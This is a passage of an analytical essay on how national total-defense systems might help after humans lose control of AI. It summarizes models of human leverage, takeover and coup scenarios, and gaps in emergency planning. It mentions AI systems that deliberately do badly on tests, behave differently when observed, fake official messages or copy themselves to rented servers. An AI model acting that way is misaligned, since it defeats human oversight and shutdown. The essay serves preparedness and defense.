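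Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that people would probably never regain control once they had lost it, so an AI could take as long as it liked to find the remaining communities. This is a good reply to the claim that isolated people would be safe, but it assumes that the AI already has RAND's fourth ability. An AI that still needed people to repair its power stations would harm itself by killing them.

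### What people could refuse to do

People still build the chips and data centers that AI runs on and keep the power lines working, so they can put pressure on an AI, or on whoever controls it, by refusing to work. A strike would not affect a self-sufficient AI, one that could maintain its own hardware, energy and supplies.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses bargaining theory to find out when this leverage ends. The model has one unit of resources for people and AI to share, and these are its main symbols:

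- *x* is the share that people get. The AI gets 1 − *x*.
- *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. It was 1 before AI and is higher with AI's help.
- *x̄* is the smallest share that keeps human labor, institutions and infrastructure going.
- *κ* (kappa) is the AI's capability, or how much it achieves with each unit of resources.
- *θ* (theta) is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human help. At 0 it can do nothing alone, and at 1 it is self-sufficient.

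People's well-being is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is their share of resources. Before AI, *s* was 1 and people had all the resources, so *x* was also 1 and their well-being was about 0.63. Let *x_h* be the share that gives them the same well-being once AI has raised *s*. Suppose also that the AI does not care about people, so it gives them resources only in return for their help.

If the AI takes everything, it achieves *κθ*. If it leaves people a share *x* that is large enough to keep them working, it achieves *κ*(1 − *x*). It gains from cooperating only if 1 − *x* is greater than *θ*, so it will never leave people more than 1 − *θ*. A deal that makes both sides better off is therefore possible only if

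*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x_h*)

where "max" means the larger of the two. Capability, *κ*, has dropped out. A brilliant AI that needs people has to offer them as much as a mediocre one does.

In Mohseni's standard example, *s* = 3 and *x̄* = 0.05, so *x_h* is one third. Leverage can then protect people only while *θ* is below two thirds.

| Independence, *θ* | Most the AI would leave people | Their well-being at that share | Compared with 0.63 before AI |
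|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 | Better |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.45 | Worse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Nothing left |

These are the best deals people could hope for. An AI that bargained well would offer less. In Mohseni's illustration of how AI might develop, people's well-being falls below its old level when *θ* is only about 0.34, so they could be worse off long before AI could manage without them.

People have a second source of leverage if they can damage the AI when cooperation breaks down. Mohseni calls the AI's loss *γ* (gamma) and measures it as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. The most the AI would leave people then rises from 1 − *θ* to 1 − *θ* + *γ*. To protect people, *γ* has to be more than 0.13 when *θ* is 0.8 and more than one third when *θ* is 1. The threat of a shutdown that people could survive would count toward *γ*.

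As AI becomes able to produce more, *γ* shrinks. Suppose people can destroy 10 units of what an AI produces. If the AI can produce 20 units, *γ* is 0.5, but if it can produce 1,000, *γ* is 0.01 and the same threat hardly matters to it.

The model can also be applied to stockpiles in another way, although this is an inference. Mohseni uses *δ* (delta) for the fraction of their old well-being that people lose if bargaining fails. An AI with all the bargaining power would leave people no better off than they would be without a deal, unless it had to pay them more to keep them working. If people would lose half of their well-being without a deal, it ends up at about 0.32. If preparation reduced the loss to 10%, it would be 0.57. National stocks would work like a strike fund, letting people hold out for a better offer. But the stocks would run out, and an AI that competed with people for land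 and energy could make the loss permanent.

A strike in one small country would probably achieve little. If Finnish technicians stopped repairing servers, the work could move to countries where technicians were still willing to do it. Mohseni shows that when several groups can supply the same thing, none of them gains from a deal, because the AI can buy from the cheapest. Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Ukraine together don't control enough of what AI needs, but the few companies that make advanced chips might.

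The result depends on several assumptions. Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, but new tasks for people might keep appearing. An AI that had no use for human land or energy might also leave people alone. The historical comparison is discouraging, though, because most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

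It could also be hard to tell when leverage was running out. If an AI expected people to halt it once they knew how capable it was, it would have a reason to do badly on tests. In the model, even an AI that cares about people would have this reason, so hiding an ability doesn't prove bad intentions.

### What if AI needs people to repair it?

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model with no bargaining. The model treats AI systems as something like species, which spread when people deploy and copy them, and it does not require an AI to plan or want anything.

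A "lineage" consists of AI copies that share the same software and infrastructure, so one failure can hit them all. In each round of training and deployment, some copies spend part of their resources on helping people, and the rest spend everything on multiplying. After a failure, people prefer to restore the copies that helped. Helping is therefore a kind of insurance. It slightly slows a copy's multiplication in normal times but makes the copy more likely to be restored after a disaster.

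The model's question is what share of helpful copies, *f*, allows a lineage to grow fastest in the long run. It depends on:

- *p*, the chance of a shared failure in each round,
- *c*, the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping,
- *h_H*, how many copies people can restore after a failure, for each copy they choose to help,
- *h_A*, how many the lineage can restore by itself, for each copy.

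If people always recognize the helpful copies and offer no other rewards,

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × *h_A*/*h_H*

with *f* set to 0 if the result is negative and to 1 if it is above 1. Lo and Zhao give an example with *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10. A lineage that cannot restore itself at all does best if 20% of its copies help people. If it can do a tenth of what people can, the share falls to about 10%. At roughly a fifth, it reaches zero.

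In this example, AI stops benefiting from being helpful while people are still five times better at repairing it. People's mistakes make this worse. If they recognized helpful copies only 90% of the time, the best share for a lineage that cannot restore itself would be about 8% instead of 20%, and below about 86% accuracy it would be zero.

In the model, AI that can't restore itself at all can't drive humanity to extinction, because a shrinking human population repairs fewer AIs and the AI population collapses too. Once AI can grow without human help, that protection is gone. The numbers of people and helpful AIs can then rise or fall together, and which happens may depend on chance. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, people came out ahead in 52%.

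Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody can yet measure most of the quantities. Their model also plays out over many rounds of training, and partly over human generations, so it is little help in understanding a sudden takeover. Its lesson for total defense is that people who know how to repair machines are valuable after a disaster, and they give society some influence beforehand, but only for as long as the machines need them.

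### Losing influence without an attack

Total defense begins with an event, such as Russia crossing a border, a power failure or a government declaring an emergency. Gradual disempowerment may happen without any such event, so total defense might never begin.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes this possibility. As Mohseni summarizes its argument, states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human work and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does their work, the government no longer needs their goodwill, even if the constitution stays the same. Mohseni compares this to states that depend little on their citizens' taxes, which tend to be less accountable to those citizens.

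Each step toward losing control of AI could be legal and even popular. A tax office uses AI because it makes fewer errors, and a company because its competitors do. Ministers follow AI advice because it is usually better than their own judgment. Nothing would justify using Finland's emergency powers, because electricity and payments would still work and decisions would come faster than before. When people notice that they can't change course, the emergency may have had no clear start, and reservists may have no enemy to fight.

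Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, by a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, considers it more likely than not that AI will completely disempower humanity and that people will go extinct, either quickly or gradually. It argues that other work on resilience is meaningless if this happens. That is true once people are extinct, but less obviously true of the years before, when independent skills and organizations might still affect the result.

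Lo and Zhao use a second model to explain why those skills might disappear. In it, people can rely on AI or stay independent of it. Independence reduces the number of children people have by a fraction, *c_H*, and benefits them only when AI systems fail, which happens with probability *p_H* in each human generation. The share of independent people that evolution favors is *p_H*/*c_H*, up to a maximum of 1.

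If staying independent of AI reduces a person's number of descendants by 30% and the chance of a failure is 6%, the share of people who stay independent is 20%. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, that share must exceed 40% for people to keep enough control over AI. More reliable AI makes the problem worse, because people have less reason to stay independent when failures are rarer. Real people don't make such decisions by counting their descendants, but a hospital has a similar incentive to stop practicing with paper forms.

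Lo and Zhao conclude that society may need institutions that keep more people independent than individual incentives would. Total defense already keeps some people independent, so it could slow gradual disempowerment in peacetime, even though nobody would mobilize it for that purpose. Conscription may also help, because a state that relies on its citizens to fight has to care whether they are willing. Citizens would lose that influence if the state replaced them with autonomous drones. Both effects are inferences, and neither is large enough to stop a whole economy from handing its decisions to AI.

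### When one AI defeats several defenses

People usually defend total defense as one layer among several: if prevention fails, containment may work, and if that fails too, people can survive and rebuild. In 2020, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, expressed this idea as a formula:

*chance of extinction = c × g × e*

The letters are separate from those in the models above. *c* is the chance that prevention fails and a catastrophe begins. If it does, *g* is the chance that the response fails and the catastrophe becomes global. If that happens, *e* is the chance that resilience fails and everyone dies. Total defense helps mainly by reducing *g* and *e*.

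The risk is the product of the three numbers, so halving any one of them halves the risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore suggest asking which number people can halve the most times for the same money. The first improvements to each layer are usually the cheapest, so a large enough budget should be spread across all three layers.

Suppose 1,000 dangerous AI systems appear one after another, and each layer stops 90% of those that reach it. Prevention stops 900, the response stops 90 of the remaining 100, and resilience stops 9 of the last 10, so only one causes extinction.

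Now suppose that 80 of the 100 systems get past prevention because they are extremely good at deceiving people and breaking into networks. The same abilities let them defeat the response and find the survivors. The other 20 are ordinary, so the response stops 18 of them and resilience usually stops the other two. About 80 systems cause extinction, instead of one in the first case.

Better shelters and larger stocks would hardly change the expected number of extinctions. If resilience failed half as often against ordinary systems, that number would fall from 80.2 to 80.1.

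The formula is still correct, because *g* and *e* are the chances of failure once the earlier layers have failed. In the second case *g* is 82% and *e* is about 98%. It would be a mistake to base them on experience with floods and wars and use 10% for each. All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many dangerous systems would be extremely capable.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for a threat from someone or something that deliberately tries to reach everybody, and they point out that such an adversary could anticipate people's survival plans. They also advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer, and mention a proposal for isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges with people always inside. Switzerland's household shelters don't meet that description. The paper's formula leaves out interactions between layers of defense, which could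 strengthen or weaken the overall protection. For example, a shutdown that people can survive strengthens the response as well as resilience.

The layers are most useful when they fail for different reasons. A stolen password can't disable a hand pump or a printed list, so they help against an AI that is powerful only through computers. They would not be enough against one that also had factories, robots and human helpers.

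### Which reserves would help in which case?

The table gives rough inferences about how much each kind of reserve would help, assuming it works without the AI or networks that have failed.

| Loss-of-control case | Stocks | Shelters | Reservists | Civil organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems disrupt one another, but none resists people | Very useful for weeks or months | Little use | Useful as extra workers | Very useful |
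| People cut networks or power to contain an AI | Very useful until one essential supply runs out | Little use | Useful for guarding sites and carrying messages | Very useful for repairs and care |
| An AI starts or worsens a war | Useful, but too small for years of failed harvests | Very useful during attacks | Very useful against human armies | Useful for evacuation and first aid |
| An AI spreads engineered pathogens | Useful if people can get food without meeting | Little use after a few days | Limited use, since gathering them could spread disease | Useful for deliveries and care, at some risk |
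| An AI has taken control but still needs human labor | Useful for sustaining a strike | Little use | Useful if they refuse to serve it | Very useful for organizing a strike |
| People gradually lose influence | No use, because nobody releases them | No use | No use as a force, though the state's need for them may slow the process | Some use in keeping skills alive |
| A hostile, self-sufficient superintelligence has taken control | A short delay at most | A short delay at most | No use | No use |

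## Who could activate the capacity if the government could not be trusted?

Most of these reserves can't be used until somebody releases them, and the strongest emergency powers in Finland and Sweden require a government declaration. If an uncontrolled AI, or a person using one, could control or impersonate the people who give the orders, it would not need to destroy any warehouses to keep the reserves from being used.

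Ministers may be cut off and unable to send orders, someone may impersonate them and send false ones, or an opponent may have captured them, in which case their orders are genuine but people shouldn't obey them. Planners have dealt with all of these situations before, but what follows about AI is inference.

### Orders given in advance

Losing contact with the capital does the least harm, because Finnish municipalities, Swiss cantons, and Ukrainian mayors and volunteers can all act without it. Finland's national stocks are an exception because their locations are secret.

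A government can also give orders before it loses contact. On April 18, 1940, nine days after Germany invaded Norway, the Swiss government and army command announced that the militia would act at once against air attacks, parachute troops and saboteurs, according to the Press Association's *Swiss Policy*. They said they would regard any report casting doubt on Switzerland's resolve to resist as enemy propaganda.

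Events in Norway probably explain the addition. On the first evening of the invasion, Vidkun Quisling, the leader of a small fascist party, went on the radio, declared himself prime minister and called off the mobilization. The German envoy then demanded that King Haakon appoint Quisling and end the resistance. The king and the government refused, but a reservist who had heard only the broadcast could easily have stayed at home.

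Another Swiss instruction from the war went further by covering the real government as well as impostors. It told people not to believe it if the Federal Council or any other authority capitulated, according to PUK EMD's *Vorkommnisse im EMD* (1990), the report of a parliamentary inquiry into the Swiss military department.

Sweden has given its whole population a similar rule in print, where nobody can change it remotely. Households received a brochure called *If war comes* in 1943, 1952 and 1961, and a new version in 2018 (Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency, *Download or order the brochure In case of crisis or war*). The 2018 version promises that Sweden will never give up if another country attacks it, and adds, "All information to the effect that resistance is to cease is false" (quoted in The Conversation, *Why Sweden's prepare for war leaflet is a waste of paper*). The English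 text of the current brochure, the fifth, shortens this to "Any suggestion to the contrary is false" (encyclopedia article, *In case of crisis or war*). Swedish phone books also used to carry the most important parts of the brochure (WordDisk, *If the war comes*).

### A surrender that nobody has to check

Someone who receives an order to stop normally has to check whether it is genuine, perhaps by verifying a code, calling back or recognizing a voice. Each check needs a channel that an opponent might control, and AI can now imitate voices and faces. The Swedish rule makes the check unnecessary because only the content of the message matters. People can reject a perfect fake, or a real announcement that a minister makes at gunpoint, without having to tell them apart.

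Ignoring every message of this kind is the better policy if

*q × harm from obeying a false message > (1 − q) × harm from ignoring a real one*

where *q* is the chance that such a message is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that obeying a false message would do 100 units of harm and ignoring a real one 20. People should then ignore the message if *q* is above one sixth, or about 17%. If both mistakes would be equally harmful, *q* has to be above 50%. Cheap and convincing fakes make *q* higher, which strengthens the case for the rule. On the other hand, an opponent who knows that nobody will obey a fake has less reason to make one.

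The faked video of President Zelensky is the closest thing to a test. On March 16, 2022, hackers posted the video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 and ran a similar message in the channel's news ticker. The fake Zelensky told soldiers to lay down their arms, but no unit appears to have done so. The fake was poor, with a head that didn't quite fit the body. A government communications center had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, and Zelensky released a genuine video the same day to deny it.

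Ukraine therefore didn't have to rely on a standing rule. Today a fake could look perfect, and the president might be captured or offline and unable to rebut it. Only the warning would still help, and a standing rule is in effect a warning given years ahead. But Sweden has never had to use its rule, so nobody knows how many Swedes would remember it and act on it.

The rule also covers only orders to stop. A fake minister could instead order every fuel truck to the wrong city, and nothing in the brochure would help the drivers recognize the trick.

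### When the order to stop is real

Governments sometimes have good reasons to stop fighting. In the late 1970s, Swiss officials considered renewing the wartime instruction. According to the PUK EMD, the foreign ministry's representative objected that the Federal Council would be giving up one of its most important decisions in advance, whatever the situation turned out to be. This view prevailed.

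Dictatorships have used similar rules. The German Propaganda Archive's *Warning! Enemy Propaganda!* reproduces part of a 1940 booklet in which the head of the SS and the German police told Germans to treat leaflets and rumors as enemy lies. By 1945, leaflets saying that Germany had lost the war were true, and people who still dismissed them risked dying for nothing.

An uncontrolled AI would have an obvious reason to fake a message that it is gone and the power can come back on, the equivalent of a false surrender. A standing rule could require grid operators to disbelieve every such message until people they know confirm it in person. But if the message is real, disbelief keeps hospitals and waterworks without power. In the earlier example, ten days of unnecessary disbelief after stocks had run out would add 30 units of harm, more than the 20 that a ten-day shutdown caused in the unprepared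 country.

The rule therefore needs an exception that is hard to fake. Local people could make small decisions, with large ones reserved for higher authorities. Swiss instructions to a wartime commander, published by Dodis, a collection of Swiss diplomatic documents, allowed temporary local agreements with neighboring enemy commanders, but only the Federal Council could decide on an agreement covering the whole army. Similarly, a town might restart its own waterworks as a trial, while reconnecting the national grid would need higher approval.

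Another option is to meet in person. The Swiss Armed Forces' *Henri Guisan* (2019) recounts that on June 25, 1940, after France's defeat, the Swiss president, Marcel Pilet-Golaz, confused the population with a radio address that mentioned a new European order. The speech was genuine and did not announce a surrender, so no rule about false messages could have helped. General Henri Guisan, who commanded the army, later summoned every commander with the rank of major or higher to the Rütli meadow and told them that the army would resist unconditionally. Nobody could have faked that meeting, but it came a month after the speech, and a single air raid could have killed most of the army's leaders.

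### Weapons hidden from a lawful government

People who refuse to surrender also need supplies that a captured government can't take away. In 1944, Finland had just signed an armistice with the Soviet Union, and many Finnish officers expected a Soviet occupation to follow. Two officers at military headquarters, Valo Nihtilä and Usko Haahti, planned to hide light infantry weapons around the country so that a guerrilla war could begin immediately. Between 5,000 and 10,000 people took part, according to WordDisk's *Weapons Cache Case*. The plan called for supplies for 8,000 men, but the participants worked so eagerly that they probably hid far more.

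The government had not approved this. The occupation never came, the authorities discovered the caches in 1945, and courts convicted 1,488 people. Their prison sentences totaled almost 400 years, an average of about three months each. Some of those involved later held senior posts. Yrjö Keinonen, who was sentenced to 14 months, commanded the Finnish Defence Forces from 1965 to 1969. Arvo Pentti, who spent 22 months in detention, became minister of defense and later ran the security service.

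A few officers could evidently create independent capacity very quickly in a country full of trained men who trusted them. But they could not control how much those men hid, and they were preparing to fight on after their lawful government had made peace. The caches would also have given the Soviet Union a good excuse to occupy Finland if it had wanted one.

### P-26 and the missing key

The Swiss resistance organization P-26 was a more deliberate attempt to solve the same problem. In 1969 the Federal Council sent every household a civil defense book that described how Swiss people might resist an occupier. The book caused embarrassment for years, according to the Swiss National Museum's *The civil defence of 1969* (2022). Colonel Albert Bachmann, who co-wrote the book, later ran a secret service that was preparing for such resistance. He lost the post after Austria caught an agent he had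 sent to watch military maneuvers in 1979, and the chief of the general staff set up P-26 in 1981 to replace the service.

By 1990 P-26 had about 400 members, half the intended number. Training took around five years and included up to nine courses of two to four days. Hidden underground stores held several hundred submachine guns, silenced rifles, anti-tank rockets and explosives. The organization also had a reserve of gold in several Swiss banks.

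The founders put P-26 outside both the army and the administration so that it could keep fighting if Switzerland capitulated or someone seized power from within. The PUK EMD quotes their reasoning that an army unit would have to obey the new rulers in either case.

This independence made it unclear who was in charge. P-26 was supposed to act "on order", but the inquiry couldn't find out whose order. Its chief admitted that the Federal Council had no key to activate or deactivate the organization. The chief and a few confidants could have activated it by themselves, and the main protection against this was choosing a trustworthy chief.

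P-26's plans covered invasion and also a takeover from within through blackmail or infiltration. The parliamentary inquiry, PUK EMD, objected that this did not rule out using P-26 against a democratic change of government if P-26's leaders decided that infiltrators were behind the result. Most members could not have judged whether their orders were lawful, because each knew only a small circle and one superior. The inquiry did not accuse the members of wanting to overthrow anyone, but it said that a secret armed organization outside the government's control was a potential danger to the constitution.

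Hardly anyone supervised P-26. None of the federal councillors the inquiry questioned knew who its chief was, and several defense ministers had thought it better to know as little as possible. Four or five members of parliament advised the chief of the general staff about once a year, without an agenda or minutes, and one of them believed P-26 belonged to the army.

The inquiry described P-26's independence as a dilemma. If the independence was not real, the Federal Council was responsible for whatever P-26 did. If it was real, the government had given away part of its power in peacetime and could not take it back once P-26 was in action.

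P-26 had defenders, one of whom argued in a debate recorded by the Swiss Parliament (1990) that preparing to resist an occupier was constitutional even without a specific law. The inquiry sympathized with the aim but insisted that only a law could assign such a task to an outside body. The need for secrecy did not justify acting without a law, since parliament could have authorized the organization openly and kept the details secret. Knowing that it existed might also have deterred an enemy. A motion before the Swiss Parliament (1990) called on the government either to propose such a law or to report that it had finished dissolving P-26. The government chose to dissolve it.

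An older objection is that secret preparation doesn't work. In 1957 the defense minister, Paul Chaudet, argued that an occupier might destroy a prepared network at once. He also pointed out that nobody can tell in advance who will be brave, and that resistance movements in Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and France had formed without preparation. The risk of a network being destroyed at once is greater against an AI. P-26 left traces in payrolls, bank accounts and purchase records, which an AI with access to government computers could search. And a member who takes orders from only one person will obey anyone who can imitate that person convincingly.

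### Independence without a secret army

Recovery from a loss of control over AI would require little of what P-26 kept underground. People would mostly need food, water, radios and repairs, and a group that could only distribute these would be poorly equipped for a coup. Parliament could therefore let local people release such supplies without the government's permission, under a public law with strict conditions. For example, the law could let any three of five named people in a region open the nearest warehouse if they agreed in person that the government was unreachable or no longer free.

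Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing to a release and an 80% chance of being available and agreeing to a justified one. If one person decided alone, those would be the chances of a wrong release and a justified one. Requiring three of the five to agree lowers the chance of a wrong release to about 0.9% and raises the chance of a justified one to about 94%.

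This assumes the five err independently. If one faked broadcast could fool all of them, the chance of a wrong release would remain near 10%. They would need different sources of information, such as a neighbor who has driven to the capital. The five could be a mayor, a doctor, a judge, the head of the waterworks and someone from the Red Cross, who are unlikely to share a political aim. Even these safeguards seem too weak for releasing guns.

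### Rulers who need people

A captured government still needs people to carry out its orders. In 1942 Quisling, who headed a government under the German occupation, tried to force Norway's teachers into an organization run by his party. Most refused, with support from parents across the country. The teachers were not pacifists and were sometimes unsure what to do, but they saw no other way. The Albert Einstein Institution's *Tyranny Could Not Quell Them* reports that Quisling publicly said the teachers had destroyed his plans.

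The need for soldiers may have limited rulers even more. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) tracks the size of armies in thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railroads made it possible to move and supply huge armies in the nineteenth century, and precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. Some political scientists argue that states offered ordinary men the vote partly because they needed so many of them to fight, though the study doesn't measure rights. Conscription makes a ruler depend on armed people who might refuse to shoot, but it doesn't guarantee freedom, since mass armies also fought for Hitler and Stalin.

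Someone planning a coup has usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse or warn others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this need, because AI systems could do these people's work and be loyal to a single leader. Developers could also build secret loyalties into systems that a government then buys, or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself. The chief of an organization like P-26 could then act without its 400 members if he had enough armed drones.

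Davidson and colleagues recommend building AI systems that refuse to help with coups, and checking them for hidden loyalties. This would restore part of the protection that human soldiers provide. But the AI would have to decide which government was lawful, as P-26's leaders would have had to after a takeover from within. A misaligned AI could also disobey a lawful government and claim to be preventing a coup.

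Total defense depends on many people who can refuse orders, so it preserves some of the older protection against a captured government. A truck driver or a substation crew can refuse a captured ministry's order, provided they can still feed their families. If the ministry controls all the grain, it can starve anyone who refuses. Food held by households and companies is therefore safer from a captured government than a central reserve, which is an argument for Switzerland's approach to storage.

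### Could an autocrat tolerate it?

An autocrat has no reason to object to grain, fuel or shelters while the state controls them. Mayors with their own budgets, voluntary groups that act without permission and reservists with rifles at home are much more threatening. For example, an organization that can feed a town without the ministry's help can also feed workers on strike.

After Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, Yugoslavia, a one-party state, gave its republics territorial forces with their own weapons, so that resistance could continue if the federal army collapsed. Its leaders presumably accepted the risk that citizens would turn these weapons against them because they feared an invasion more. In 1990, with the federation breaking up, the army tried to take the weapons back. Slovenia kept some of them and used them in 1991 in a ten-day war for independence.

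An autocrat who feared AI enough might make the same choice, because everyone in a highly centralized state waits for orders from one office. An AI that captured or impersonated that office could direct the whole country, with no independent court, parliament or newspaper to contradict it. But disloyal officers and rebellious citizens have overthrown many autocrats, and no ruler has yet lost power to an AI, so most autocrats would probably keep the stocks under central control and automate the police. Nobody would then have permission to open the warehouses if the orders stopped coming.

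## What would have to be added, and could other countries build it?

Total defense planners have had little reason to prepare for finding an uncontrolled AI or switching it off, and permission to open a warehouse doesn't help with either. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have listed what a society should have ready for serious AI incidents. Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Ukraine already have part of what these researchers recommend, but most other countries would have to start with less.

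### Tasks for every level of society

The most detailed list is in Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). Jackson, who works at RAND, starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which is that in complex systems with tightly connected parts, failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, however good the safety devices are. Companies are now adding fast-acting AI agents to such systems, so Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become regular.

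Jackson borrows from American civil defense in the Cold War and from preparations for terrorism after 2001, and gives everyone something to do.

| Who | Jackson's tasks | What the four countries have |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Check important AI answers, keep some money where an AI agent can't reach it, report misbehaving AI | Household supplies and, in Sweden, advice to keep cash |
| Firms | Limit what agents may do and how fast, plan for AI failures | Continuity plans and Finland's industry pools |
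| Infrastructure operators | Keep ways of running without AI, find out quickly what went wrong | Some manual controls and experienced repair crews |
| State and local governments | Prepare backup communications, hold exercises, check their power to disconnect a system | Local contingency plans and emergency meeting points |
| National governments | Educate the public, help firms, set rules on insurance and liability | Stocks, emergency laws and coordinating committees |

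Finland already divides work in a similar way. Its industry pools could start passing Jackson's advice to firms almost immediately, whereas a country without such groups would first have to set them up.

Jackson also offers governments a selfish reason to spend money on this. A country that adopts advanced AI later but suffers less from accidents can overtake the leader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings each country 100 units of benefit a year and that the leader loses 95 of them to accidents, leaving 5. A second country starts five years later, when the leader is 25 units ahead. If it loses 5% less to accidents than the leader does, it keeps 9.75 units a year and catches up in a little over five years.

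But this depends on accidents using up nearly all the benefits. If they used up only 50 units a year, the leader would be 250 units ahead when the second country started, and catching up would take 100 years. A finance minister who expects AI accidents to do little damage will not find the argument very persuasive.

Jackson deliberately leaves out extinction and other extreme cases and concentrates on incidents too small to be national catastrophes. The tasks in the table would help a country through a short crisis. A loss of control could require many of the same tasks on a much larger scale, and some that are not in the table.

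### When does the emergency begin?

Somebody first has to decide that there is an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Researchers and governments don't agree on which warning signs matter most. Detection relies mainly on AI developers, whose models may behave differently in tests than in real use.

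Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should establish procedures for raising the alarm and rehearse them regularly. Governments should protect whistleblowers, track large computing resources and consider requiring reports of AI incidents. A fast response matters because containment may fail once an AI has gained control of significant resources.

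Finland's emergency law mostly deals with failed or threatened services, so it might not cover an AI that had copied itself to rented servers but had not yet damaged anything. That would probably be the easiest time to stop it. This reading of the law is an inference, since no Finnish government has had to decide such a case.

According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the national emergency plan that China released in February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Listing them makes it easier to assign responsibility in advance, but it doesn't show that anyone has trained to respond to one.

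### Thirteen capabilities out of 65

Governments usually plan for the risks they consider most likely and most harmful, which can leave them unprepared for others. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes planning instead around what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises.

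Their method has three steps:

1. Collect scenarios that differ as much as possible. The pilot covered loss of control, concentration of power, and AI used in biological or cyber attacks. Loss-of-control scenarios vary by whether the AI's deployment is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has been improving itself.
2. Rate each government capability in each scenario. A capability combines an action with a target, such as containing an AI model or mobilizing institutions. Raters judge whether it applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.
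3. Choose a rule for setting priorities. A cautious government might want capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely do harm, while another might buy insurance against only the worst cases.

The full exercise would cover 65 capabilities across 28 scenarios, or 1,820 combinations. Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the capabilities, each at most twice. They judged that governments would generally have to prepare 12 of these 13 in advance. Existing institutions could improvise part of the response to biological and cyber attacks, but much less of the response to a loss of control.

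Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no realistic substitute for any of them. If that is right, a country that has most of what it needs may still fail. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would work is about 28%. Raising each to 99% would increase that to about 89%.

Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under every rule except one, which counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome. Under that rule, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI's deployment qualified in 32%, the highest share. Finland and Switzerland have spent decades on mobilizing institutions but have little experience containing an AI.

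These figures are very tentative. The research team did the ratings itself and says it isn't strongly committed to the results, which also depend on the choice of scenarios. The 13 capabilities may not be typical, so we can't conclude that a loss of control requires 60 of the 65. The pilot assumes a generally competent government and doesn't measure which capabilities any real country has.

The list would also need regular revision. American planners kept using 15 national scenarios from the mid-2000s, 12 of them about terrorism, long after the threats had changed. Sweden's K-company forms went out of date in much the same way.

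### Four gaps

Countries would first have to add exercises in which staff work without AI. A blackout caused by AI might look like one caused by a thunderstorm, but Jackson points out that instead of clearing fallen trees, crews might have to shut down an AI system and then remove bad data from the power company's computers. An ordinary blackout exercise wouldn't test this. Staff would need to practice without the AI and without the schedules, forecasts and stock lists it had produced, because any of these could be wrong.

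The best time for such an exercise is before an organization automates the work. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that replacing workers with AI leaves fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse course. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *proving human fallback before ai runs the system*, applies this to hospitals that use AI to sort alarms and flag abnormal test results. A health ministry could require each hospital to show, before buying such a system, that a night shift can cope without it, and to repeat the test every year.

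Communications that don't rely on ordinary networks are also missing. *Civil Defense in the 21st Century* (Thomas, Shelton and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organization CNA, reports that most backup systems in the United States serve only emergency workers. The public can receive warnings on special weather radios, but few households own one. CNA recommends stockpiling equipment and supporting community systems such as amateur radio.

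Amateur radio operators can talk across a region without a phone network, using batteries or a generator. Their messages can be short, slow and easy to overhear, but a town could still use them to ask for fuel or report that its water is safe. An AI with a transmitter could imitate an operator's voice, so operators would need printed codes or another way to check who is speaking. Switzerland could close part of this gap cheaply by keeping its FM emergency radio.

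The third gap is legal authority to switch systems off. According to Jackson, firefighters may clearly cut the power to a burning building, but it is much less clear whether they may cut it to a data center because an AI agent inside seems to be disrupting the local water supply. The data center may also run systems for hundreds of other customers, and its operator may not be able to tell which system is responsible. Without the technical means to stop a single system, officials would have to choose between letting it run and cutting off every customer.

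To prepare for a model escaping to rented cloud computers, a country would have to decide in law who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, and whether that agency could order a foreign company to shut down a server. Finland's principle that everyone keeps their usual job doesn't settle this, because no authority's usual job is to deal with an uncontrolled AI. The law would also need time limits and review by a court or parliament, because without them a government could use the same power to silence a newspaper.

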